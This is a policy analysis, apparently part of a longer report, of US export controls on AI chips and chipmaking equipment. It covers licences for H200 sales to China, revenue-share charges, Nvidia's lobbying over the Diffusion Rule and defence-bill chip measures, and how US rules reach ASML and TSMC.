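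Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records Congress later published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Among the main buyers, ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, and Alibaba could buy 75,000 from Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

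Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, was less critical, saying that an agency approving about one in four requested chips was not waving everything through. The ratio is weak evidence either way, since a seller that expects cuts can ask for more.

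Few of the approved chips arrived. The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress that the quantity delivered was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August people familiar with the matter said ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia's licensed sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or less than a tenth of the number approved.

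Beijing caused much of the shortfall by blocking imports of the H200 and then only partly loosening the block. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

On 17 November 2026 Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would make no more licensed shipments of H200-generation chips to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China than Jensen Huang was.

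### Two payments and their legal basis

The 15 per cent share was an arrangement between the White House and two companies. No statute set it, and Kress said in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation "codifying such requirement". The constitutional objection rests on Article I, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government had based it on the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a fee for services. A percentage of chip revenue has the same flaw. The statutory objection is that the Export Control Reform Act bans fees for considering a licence application.

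The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, though their agreement means less when the government can refuse the licence. The payment was also arguably for making sales, not for having an application considered. The government's best answer is that a chip shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to China may never be an article "exported from any State".

The 25 per cent charge has a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 Trump imposed it as a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The chips are made in Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. But BIS requires independent testing in the United States before it will license them, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will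 allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports, so they have to enter the country and incur the tariff. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

An import duty falls outside the literal wording of the export clause, but critics can still argue that a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax. They can also ask how importing an H200 threatens national security when American buyers may import the same chip duty-free. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on section 232, so this charge would probably be harder to overturn than the first.

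Either payment might remain in place simply because nobody with standing sues. Nvidia and AMD are the most clearly harmed, but they need the government to approve their next licences. Critics, including members of Congress, might struggle to show a court that the charge harms them personally.

### The government's own reason to say yes

A government that takes a share of export sales gets money only from the sales it approves. Suppose a company wants to sell $1 billion of chips to China, and officials judge that the sale would do a net $200 million of harm to American security. Without a charge, they should refuse. With a 25 per cent charge, the Treasury receives $250 million, so approval appears to leave the country $50 million better off, even though the chips are just as dangerous as before.

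The sums have been small so far. A 25 per cent charge on $2.4 billion of licensed sales comes to at most $600 million. Huang once described China as a $50 billion opportunity, according to Fortune (2025), and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion. The federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, and the officials who review licences keep none of the proceeds. BIS also approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, and an agency trying to maximise revenue would have approved more. The charge probably matters more politically, because it lets a president present an unpopular sale as a good deal for taxpayers.

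A government that sells supply itself also has a revenue interest. When the Atomic Energy Commission sold uranium enrichment, the government received the whole price, so it would have lost more per sale by cutting off supply than it does by refusing an H200 licence. But nothing in the 1975 documents on South Korea suggests that lost enrichment revenue restrained American officials.

The charge matters to partners mostly because it shapes their expectations. Washington had described the limits on the H20 and H200 as a matter of national security, then offered relief from them for a percentage of sales revenue. A partner told to change some policy may conclude that it can offer money instead, perhaps as investment or a large purchase of American goods. If so, it will lower its estimate of p, the chance of a cutoff if it keeps the policy. The episode also gives partners some reassurance, because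 it shows that Washington will lift a restriction when it gets something in return.

The charge applies to older chips that go to China through American testing laboratories, while a chip shipped from Taiwan to a partner normally incurs no charge. The Treasury therefore earns more from an H200 sold to China, an adversary, than from one sold to a partner.

### What it costs to refuse one partner

Nvidia's conduct over China supports the idea that revenue makes companies resist restrictions. It redesigned products to fit under the limits, pressed for licences, and accepted charges of 15 and then 25 per cent rather than leave the market. But when a sale to a partner falls through, a company can often sell the same chips to another buyer and lose little money.

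For most of the past two years, demand has exceeded what Nvidia could supply. "The clouds are sold out," Kress told investors in the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In August 2026 the company forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for its next financial year and warned of memory component shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026).

Suppose a partner orders 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, or $800 million in total, and Washington refuses the licence. Each chip costs $10,000 to make, which gives a gross margin in line with Nvidia's. Finding another buyer and changing the delivery costs $500 a chip. These prices are invented but realistic.

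| Demand in the United States | What happens to the chips | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | An American buyer pays the full $40,000 | $10 million |
| Softer demand | American buyers pay $34,000 | $130 million |
| Glut, chips not yet made | The company makes 20,000 fewer | $600 million |
| Glut, chips already made | Nobody buys them | $800 million |

During a shortage, a refusal costs the company about 1 per cent of the order, which gives it little reason to fight the White House. In a glut, the same refusal costs it 60 to 80 times as much. The seller's resistance, which lowers p in the first section's model, therefore depends on the state of the chip market as well as on who owns the company.

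Nvidia's willingness to pay the 25 per cent charge is hard to explain on this account. If it could sell every H200 at home for the same price, it would earn more by doing so than by giving up a quarter of the revenue to sell in China. Either American buyers no longer wanted this older chip at that price, or Nvidia was paying to keep a place in the Chinese market, and both may be true. The first explanation would mean that some products are hard to sell elsewhere even during a general shortage.

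Nvidia tailored its H20 chip to China and took a $4.5 billion charge when that market closed. Selling some of the stock elsewhere added only $180 million to its results for the following quarter. Partners usually order the same standard chips as American customers, which Nvidia could more easily sell to other buyers. Its losses in China therefore probably exaggerate what it would lose if Washington cut off Malaysia or Brazil.

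Shortages also end, and Nvidia has made itself more exposed to that. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia would still owe suppliers this money if its customers disappeared. The commitments are more than three times its current quarterly revenue, so in a downturn Nvidia would need every buyer it could find.

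Some of the demand at home also depends on Nvidia's own financial support. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres that an affiliate of OpenAI will use in Pike County, Ohio, where the government's Portsmouth plant once enriched uranium. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia equipment. Nvidia may have wanted mainly to keep rivals out. But if it had to offer the guarantee to secure the customer, it cannot be entirely sure of finding another buyer for every chip a partner does not get.

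A chip shortage can reduce Washington's leverage, because a licence does not oblige Nvidia to supply a compliant partner before American buyers who want the same chips. Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because the company no longer objects to a cut, but delivery delays raise q from 0.1 to 0.45. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and the partner in the first section's model refuses.

In November 2026 Nvidia gave up licensed China sales worth about 2 per cent of its revenue. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter without any data-centre chip sales to China, which implies growth even after allowing for that quarter's extra week. This fits the scarcity argument, but the timing suggests politics mattered too. Huang had just resigned, Congress was preparing hearings, and California's attorney general had opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. A company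 under that much scrutiny might drop a profitable business it would otherwise defend.

### Do lost markets build rivals?

Nvidia's main reply is that the resale argument is based only on this year's sales. Nvidia argues that customers who cannot buy American chips buy from Huawei or another Chinese maker. That revenue pays for better Chinese chips, and programmers adapt their software to run on them. Eventually the Chinese maker exports to other countries, giving an alternative to partners that once had none to Nvidia. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument for selling China enough chips to keep its developers attached to American technology.

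In the worked example, suppose the partner would have placed the same $800 million order every year for five years, but switches permanently to a rival after the refusal. If the shortage lasts two more years, Nvidia loses almost nothing in those years, then $600 million of margin in each of the remaining three, or $1.8 billion in total. If no rival can supply the partner, the partner comes back to Nvidia and most of that loss disappears. Nvidia's reply therefore depends on how good the rivals' chips are and how many they can make.

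There is some evidence that Chinese chips are improving. Kress cited growing competition in China to explain the missing H20 orders. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August 2026, Chinese chips had cornered their home market and the H200 had arrived too late to change that. If American controls had been the only obstacle, the approval of 879,000 chips should have led to a rush of deliveries.

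But it is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China's government was already promoting domestic chips under its Made in China 2025 plan, published seven years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. In 2026 Beijing held back imports that Washington had already licensed. Nvidia can fairly answer that the controls convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. If that is right, reopening sales does not undo the damage, which weakens the case for selling the H200.

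The applications for 3.4 million chips, however, suggest that Huawei cannot yet supply equally good chips in volume. Sellers may have inflated the number, but they evidently expected Chinese companies to want many older-generation American chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. He was defending the controls at the time, and Chinese output has had more than a year to grow since. Even so, if Huawei still cannot meet demand in China, it has little to offer a partner that has lost its American supply.

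Controls on China have probably hastened, rather than caused, the growth of Chinese chipmakers. Similarly, when the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, customers turned to European plants that governments had already begun to plan. Threats against partners would strengthen rival suppliers more slowly. One refused order in Malaysia would hardly pay for a new generation of Huawei chips. But if Washington threatened many partners, or changed its terms every year, more of them would spend some of their money on a second supplier, even an inferior one. D, the loss that makes the threat effective, would then shrink even for partners that Washington had never threatened.

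## How companies lobby over chip exports

Nvidia argues that export controls strengthen its Chinese rivals, and its executives have made this argument to Congress, the Commerce Department and the president. If such lobbying usually works, a partner threatened with a cut in chip supply may expect the companies to talk Washington out of it. That expectation lowers p in the first section's model. Since 2025 the companies have won some important lobbying fights and lost others, and in one they lobbied against each other.

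### Channels and spending

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Nvidia used to spend about $350,000 a year, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. In the first quarter of 2025 alone, it spent close to $1 million, according to a Senate filing cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. It spent more than $1.7 million in the first half of the year, and Legis1 puts its third-quarter spending at $1.9 million. Nvidia also hired BGR Government Affairs, an established Washington firm, after relying on smaller ones.

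Nvidia spent at least $3.6 million on lobbying in these nine months, about ten times what it used to spend in a year. But at its fiscal 2026 rate, it takes in that much revenue in about nine minutes, so it could easily have spent far more. The lobbying filings also cover antitrust, data-centre electricity and AI regulation, so they are a poor measure of how hard the company lobbied over exports.

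A trade association lets companies share the cost of lobbying and present their demands as the whole industry's view. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on a nearly $10.5 million effort to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board. The association represents many chip companies, so the sum does not measure Nvidia's own spending.

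Private conversations with officials may matter more than either kind of spending. According to CBS News's sources, Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dealt with President Trump directly. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes a general strategy among technology companies of spending record sums, visiting the White House and flattering the president.

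The companies and their supporters also argue in public. The news article *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes an "unconventional lobbying blitz" in which Nvidia portrayed rules proposed by Republicans as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers". A year later, Tiahrt (2026) urged conservative readers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to oppose chip measures in the annual defence bill, arguing that they would harm the industry. Such columns give sympathetic members of Congress a patriotic reason to vote with the companies.

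### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Most earlier chip controls focused on China and a few other adversaries, but this rule would also have limited what many friendly countries could buy.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt partners | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and 13 others | No national cap |
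| Capped countries | Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia and most of the rest of the world | A default national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Barred countries | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Almost none |

The caps limit total processing performance (TPP), which is 36,000 for each B200 chip. Malaysia's cap would have allowed about 22,000 B200s over three years. A single buyer could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 750 B200s, without using any of the national cap. The Johor order of 1,000 B200s came to 36 million TPP, so it would have needed a licence and used almost 5 per cent of Malaysia's cap.

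A country with a cap on its chip imports could double its allowance if its government signed an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Large American cloud companies could get general approval to build data centres in capped countries, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

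The offer to double the cap was unusually clear because partners could read in advance what Washington wanted and how many chips they would get in return. Such clarity helps reassure partners, as long as they expect the rule to last.

Nvidia objected that the rule would control technology already common in ordinary computers and push other countries towards foreign suppliers. Oracle, a cloud company with large plans overseas, warned that the rule would shrink the market for American firms. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it "onerous" and asked the Biden administration to leave the decision to its successor. Partner governments also complained. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members faced caps, and the European Commission said that chip sales to Europe were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

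Technology companies disagreed about the rule. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the numerical caps but keep the security conditions for data centres, which it could meet more easily than smaller competitors. Anthropic, an AI developer that buys computing power and does not sell chips, supported the rule and wanted to reduce the limit on orders exempt from licensing.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. This was the outcome Nvidia wanted. But the industry had made much the same case to Biden's officials, who published the rule anyway, so the change of government probably mattered more than the lobbying. Trump's officials had their own objections. BIS said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Trump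 was touring the Gulf that week, and his administration preferred to negotiate chip supplies country by country.

Lobbying may still explain the form of the decision. Officials who disliked the caps could have kept the security conditions, as Microsoft suggested, but they dropped the whole system without a replacement. Partners got more chips but less certainty, since Washington no longer published the conditions for a larger supply. Eighteen months later, the November 2026 rule brought licensing back for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

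### The GAIN AI Act

In the second half of 2025, Nvidia and some of its largest customers took opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to certain foreign ones. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it with support from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Senate included it in its version of the defence bill for 2026.

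Reports differ on which foreign buyers American firms would have priority over. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reports that American firms would have priority over foreign-owned entities, and that supporters wanted them served ahead of the rest of the world. The later article on Nvidia's lobbying describes priority over Chinese businesses only.

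If American buyers had priority only over Chinese buyers, a Malaysian data centre would keep its place in the queue or even move up. Priority over all foreign buyers could leave a partner waiting until American hyperscalers had enough chips, even if it had accepted every American demand. In the first section's model, this wider priority would raise q during a shortage, because supply might fail even after the partner complied.

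Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. Both companies bought enormous quantities of chips and would have gained from guaranteed priority in buying them. Nvidia answered that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers, but this was hard to defend because Nvidia itself had told investors about a chip shortage at the time.

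Huang met Trump at the White House on 3 December 2025 and also spoke to Republican senators that day. White House officials had already pressed Congress to drop the measure, and the final defence bill left it out. Five days after the meeting, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Nvidia's victory was incomplete, because the January 2026 licensing policy for China still protected factory capacity for American users, a weaker form of what the bill's supporters wanted. A year after the fight, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States should be first in line for the best chips and should get more than any other country. Nvidia could accept this as a principle while opposing a legal duty that would constrain each sale, but partners can learn from the statement that Nvidia also puts them behind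 the United States.

The GAIN AI Act is good evidence that companies do not all resist export controls. Hyperscalers may support a restriction that leaves more chips for them. If Washington threatened to cut off a partner during a shortage, Nvidia might object while its American customers quietly welcomed the extra supply.

### Writing the H200 licences

Lobbying continued after Trump approved H200 sales, because BIS still had to decide which Chinese customers could buy the chips and on what terms. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described this stage under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) made his full interview public five days later.

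Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, describes the testimony of Nvidia's top lawyer, Teter, and cites the transcript. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wanted one set of licence terms and asked Teter to help work them out. Teter sent a draft to prospective Chinese buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and put their edits into a proposal for the government. He then joined a call with American agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

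Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of at least $1 billion. Teter could not recall the final threshold. He said more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. He also knew of no Nvidia inspections inside China to confirm where delivered chips had gone.

Regulators often ask companies whether a proposed rule is workable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff who know how a Chinese cloud company operates. But in this case the seller relayed the buyers' objections during the drafting of controls meant to restrain those buyers. This is the clearest evidence of company influence in the dispute over chips, and it concerns the details of a policy Trump had already announced.

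Partners might also lobby through chip companies. A data-centre operator in Johor has little access to BIS, but Nvidia has a great deal and wants the sale. Nvidia could explain to BIS which conditions the operator can meet. It could also help the operator's government soften a condition that Washington had hoped to use as leverage.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster. Three people with knowledge of the matter described the pressure. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two of them said Kessler told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

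The sources are anonymous, and their account does not show that Nvidia asked for the pressure. Overruling another department is not irregular in itself, because that department can appeal to more senior officials. The report would be more serious if Kessler had prevented an appeal.

If the account is right, one official could strongly influence how fast applications moved, even when other agencies objected. The licensing office would then be more useful for coercion, because that official could slow a partner's applications and speed them up once the partner complied. Assurance would also depend on whoever held the job.

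### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and presidents rarely veto it, so members attach measures that might not become law on their own. Four chip bills competed for a place in the version for fiscal 2027.

| Bill | What it would do | Possible effect on partners |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Put limits on the most advanced chips for countries of concern into law and give Congress more power over export licences | Mostly indirect, since it concerns sales to adversaries |
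| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips | Washington could detect diversion from a partner's data centres more easily |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China | Partners that make the equipment would face American demands |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce the means to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia-powered computing abroad | Data centres in partner countries could lose Chinese customers |

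In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would give Congress 30 days to review certain chip licences before they took effect, much as it reviews arms sales. Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The committee vote was 42 to 2, although allies of the administration had campaigned against the bill online. The procedure resembles the waiting period for nuclear agreements, but the check is weaker than the one Congress gave itself in 1974, which let it reject those agreements without the president's signature.

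The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the November 2026 rule by letting Commerce regulate the rental of computing power as well as the supply of chips. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

A legal requirement to track chips' locations could strengthen coercion as well as denial. If Washington can tell that chips have moved from Thailand to Malaysia, a partner under threat will find it harder to replace lost supply through its neighbours. Nvidia has developed its own monitoring technology, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect smuggling. A voluntary system may be useful, but it would leave Nvidia with more control over the information than a legal requirement would.

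The MATCH Act comes closest to coercion in the sense used here, because it is meant to change what allied governments do. The other three bills mainly support denial. They affect partners because chips pass through their territory or Chinese companies rent computing there.

In July 2026 Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved one.

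Nvidia and AMD tried to get the chip provisions removed or softened. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, cites a Politico report from 29 September that both companies had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the administration to intervene with Congress. Huang was expected at the White House that day for a meeting on AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

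Six weeks later Johnson was publicly supporting limits. He told reporters on 12 November that there was "a developing consensus in Congress", according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Two days earlier, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had listed three chip measures that might be included in the defence bill.

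Congress was still considering the four bills in early December 2026, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign a defence bill that contained them, because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65 per cent and expected concessions on both sides. He is a campaigner, though, and lawmakers had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defence bill at a similar stage.

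### Huang's resignation and return

Johnson made the remark after Jensen Huang had resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government, which Beijing has denied. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned.

The episode quickly weakened the industry's position in Congress. Lawmakers of both parties called for tighter controls, and some criticised Lutnick for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether he should leave his post. Chinese AI companies tried to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad before new limits arrived. Nvidia stopped its licensed H200 shipments to China on 17 November, and two days later the government published the new rule on data centres.

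The scandal probably sped up some of these decisions, but it did not create the policies behind them. The AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the Senate's bill since July, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months earlier. Officials had probably also begun work on the November rule before the resignation, given the rule's length and the reports already circulating. The scandal's main effect was to make it risky for politicians to be seen helping Nvidia.

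At the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Warren wanted to know how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

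The hearings also raised the possibility that Nvidia had approached the government to benefit a customer. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to talk to officials about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). His answer shows that he had doubts but does not establish a motive. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

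Nvidia had no single executive responsible for export controls, according to Teter's testimony as reported in AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). This matters for licensing because BIS relies heavily on the seller to check its customers. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on national security and exports. More careful checks would make controls easier to enforce against a partner, whatever the company thought of the policy.

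Trump called Huang twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Gjesvik's study of internet cables found that governments lose authority when they lack informal ties to a network's owners. Washington has kept such ties to Nvidia. A president could use them to ask Huang to prioritise a partner's order, which a licence cannot require. So far, though, the public evidence mostly concerns what Huang asked of the president.

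### Did lobbying decide the policy?

Companies often lobby for what officials already want. Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. Lutnick has defended some chip sales to China on similar grounds, and Trump's administration made exporting American AI systems a goal in its own right. When a company asks for a licence that officials already think will serve the country, approval is weak evidence that the company changed their minds.

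The H20 chip is a better test of whether lobbying works. In early April 2025, after Nvidia's record quarter of lobbying spending, Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and news outlets then reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. Within days the government imposed the licence requirement anyway, so the lobbying had not protected a product worth billions of dollars a year.

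The US government agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, shortly after Huang had met Trump again. Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed. China's control over the magnets may have influenced the decision more than Nvidia's lobbying did.

The administration also had several motives for allowing H200 sales to China. Teter testified that it wanted the sales to raise money for the Treasury, and Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce only weeks before. The H200 was an older chip, which made the sale easier to defend. Trump did not approve Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China, although Huang had argued for wider access to that market. Lobbying may have helped to loosen the export limits, but officials still kept limits that cost Nvidia potential sales.

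The administration expected 15 per cent of the proceeds from H20 sales, but Teter testified that Nvidia refused to pay because no law required it to, and that the government received nothing from the few chips sold. Trump then imposed the 25 per cent charge on the H200 as a tariff, which Nvidia could not refuse. An informal bargain with a chip company may therefore be less reliable than the president's announcement suggests, while a published legal duty is harder to escape.

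Lobbying seems to have mattered most where officials were already sympathetic and were deciding how far to go, how soon, or on what terms. It did not stop Biden's officials from publishing the Diffusion Rule or Trump's from restricting the H20. With White House support, the companies kept one measure out of Congress's 2026 defence bill, then faced four measures the following year. A count of wins and losses would understate their influence, because it cannot include the rules that officials decided not to propose.

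Nearly all of this evidence concerns China, which is a much larger market for Nvidia than most partners are and home to the competitors it fears most. Nvidia would probably fight less hard for one order in Brazil, especially in a shortage. But if the US threatened many partners at once, they could reasonably expect chip sellers, cloud companies and foreign governments to oppose it together, as they did with the Diffusion Rule's caps.

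The coalition might come too late to help. Companies had four months after the Diffusion Rule was published before they had to comply with most of it, which gave them time to lobby a new administration. Most of the November 2026 rule took effect immediately, so a buyer in Malaysia already needs a licence, even if Nvidia's objections later prove persuasive.

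## When the company is foreign: ASML and TSMC

Nvidia needs US export licences because it is an American company. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, but they often need US licences too. Washington may need either company's help to cut off another country, and it may also want leverage over their home governments, which are US partners.

### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML makes two main kinds of lithography machine. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the most advanced chips. Its deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use longer-wavelength light and can print chips down to what the industry calls 7 nanometres, a few generations behind the best.

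ASML cannot finish an EUV machine without a light source from California. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, builds the source with the German laser-maker Trumpf. It has more than 450,000 parts. Dylan describes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* how a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius.

US export rules cover a foreign product if American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination make up more than a set share of its value. This share, called the de minimis threshold, is 25 per cent for most destinations. A €60 million DUV machine that ASML sells to a Chinese factory might contain €9 million of such parts. That is 15 per cent of its value, so this rule does not apply. If Washington lowers the threshold to zero, the machine needs a US licence, and would need one even if it contained only a single €100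 controlled part.

In October 2023 Washington set the US-content threshold at zero for certain older DUV machines going to advanced chip factories. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) interprets the rule as covering even machines with no American inputs, which a content threshold normally wouldn't cover. The difference hardly matters for ASML, because its machines contain American parts.

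The foreign direct product rule depends on how a company makes a product, so it can cover goods with nothing American inside them. It applies to TSMC because the company's Taiwanese factories use American tools. In December 2024 Washington extended the rule for chipmaking equipment. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Lind and Mastanduno, cites an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that a single American chip in the plant that makes a machine could now bring the machine under US control.

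If a Dutch or Taiwanese company ignored US export controls, the Commerce Department could fine it or stop American suppliers from selling to it. A ban on sales would leave ASML without light sources.

### ASML sells ahead of the controls

Export controls have covered sales of ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019, and the company says it has never shipped one there. From 2022 to 2024, Washington negotiated with the Netherlands to restrict sales of DUV immersion machines as well. The table is based on Dylan's account.

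| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit DUV sales to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Sets a zero threshold for some older DUV machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for those older machines, which ends the US claim over them |
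| December 2024 | United States | Controls the re-export of ASML machines from third countries |

The Dutch controls did not stop deliveries at first. In September 2023 the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January, and the company reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. From 2022 to 2023, China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent, and its share of the company's DUV immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent. Both ASML and its Chinese customers had good reason to complete deliveries before the licences expired.

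American officials thought the shipments went against the January deal. One former official told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Another said that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, responded to American criticism by blaming the Dutch government. Dutch officials were surprised at how many machines the company had sold. Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in November 2023, and in January 2024 the government revoked the licences for two of the newest models.

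Accounts also differ on ASML's part in the talks. Wennink said in January 2023 that the company had no representatives at the negotiations (Fortune 2023). Dylan's interviewees recalled that ASML and the Dutch government joined calls together and negotiated jointly with the Americans. The accounts could both be right if ASML joined later or stayed out of the formal sessions. Either way, the company and the Dutch government could each tell Washington that the other was the obstacle, much as American diplomats told Seoul in 1975 that the real obstacle was Congress.

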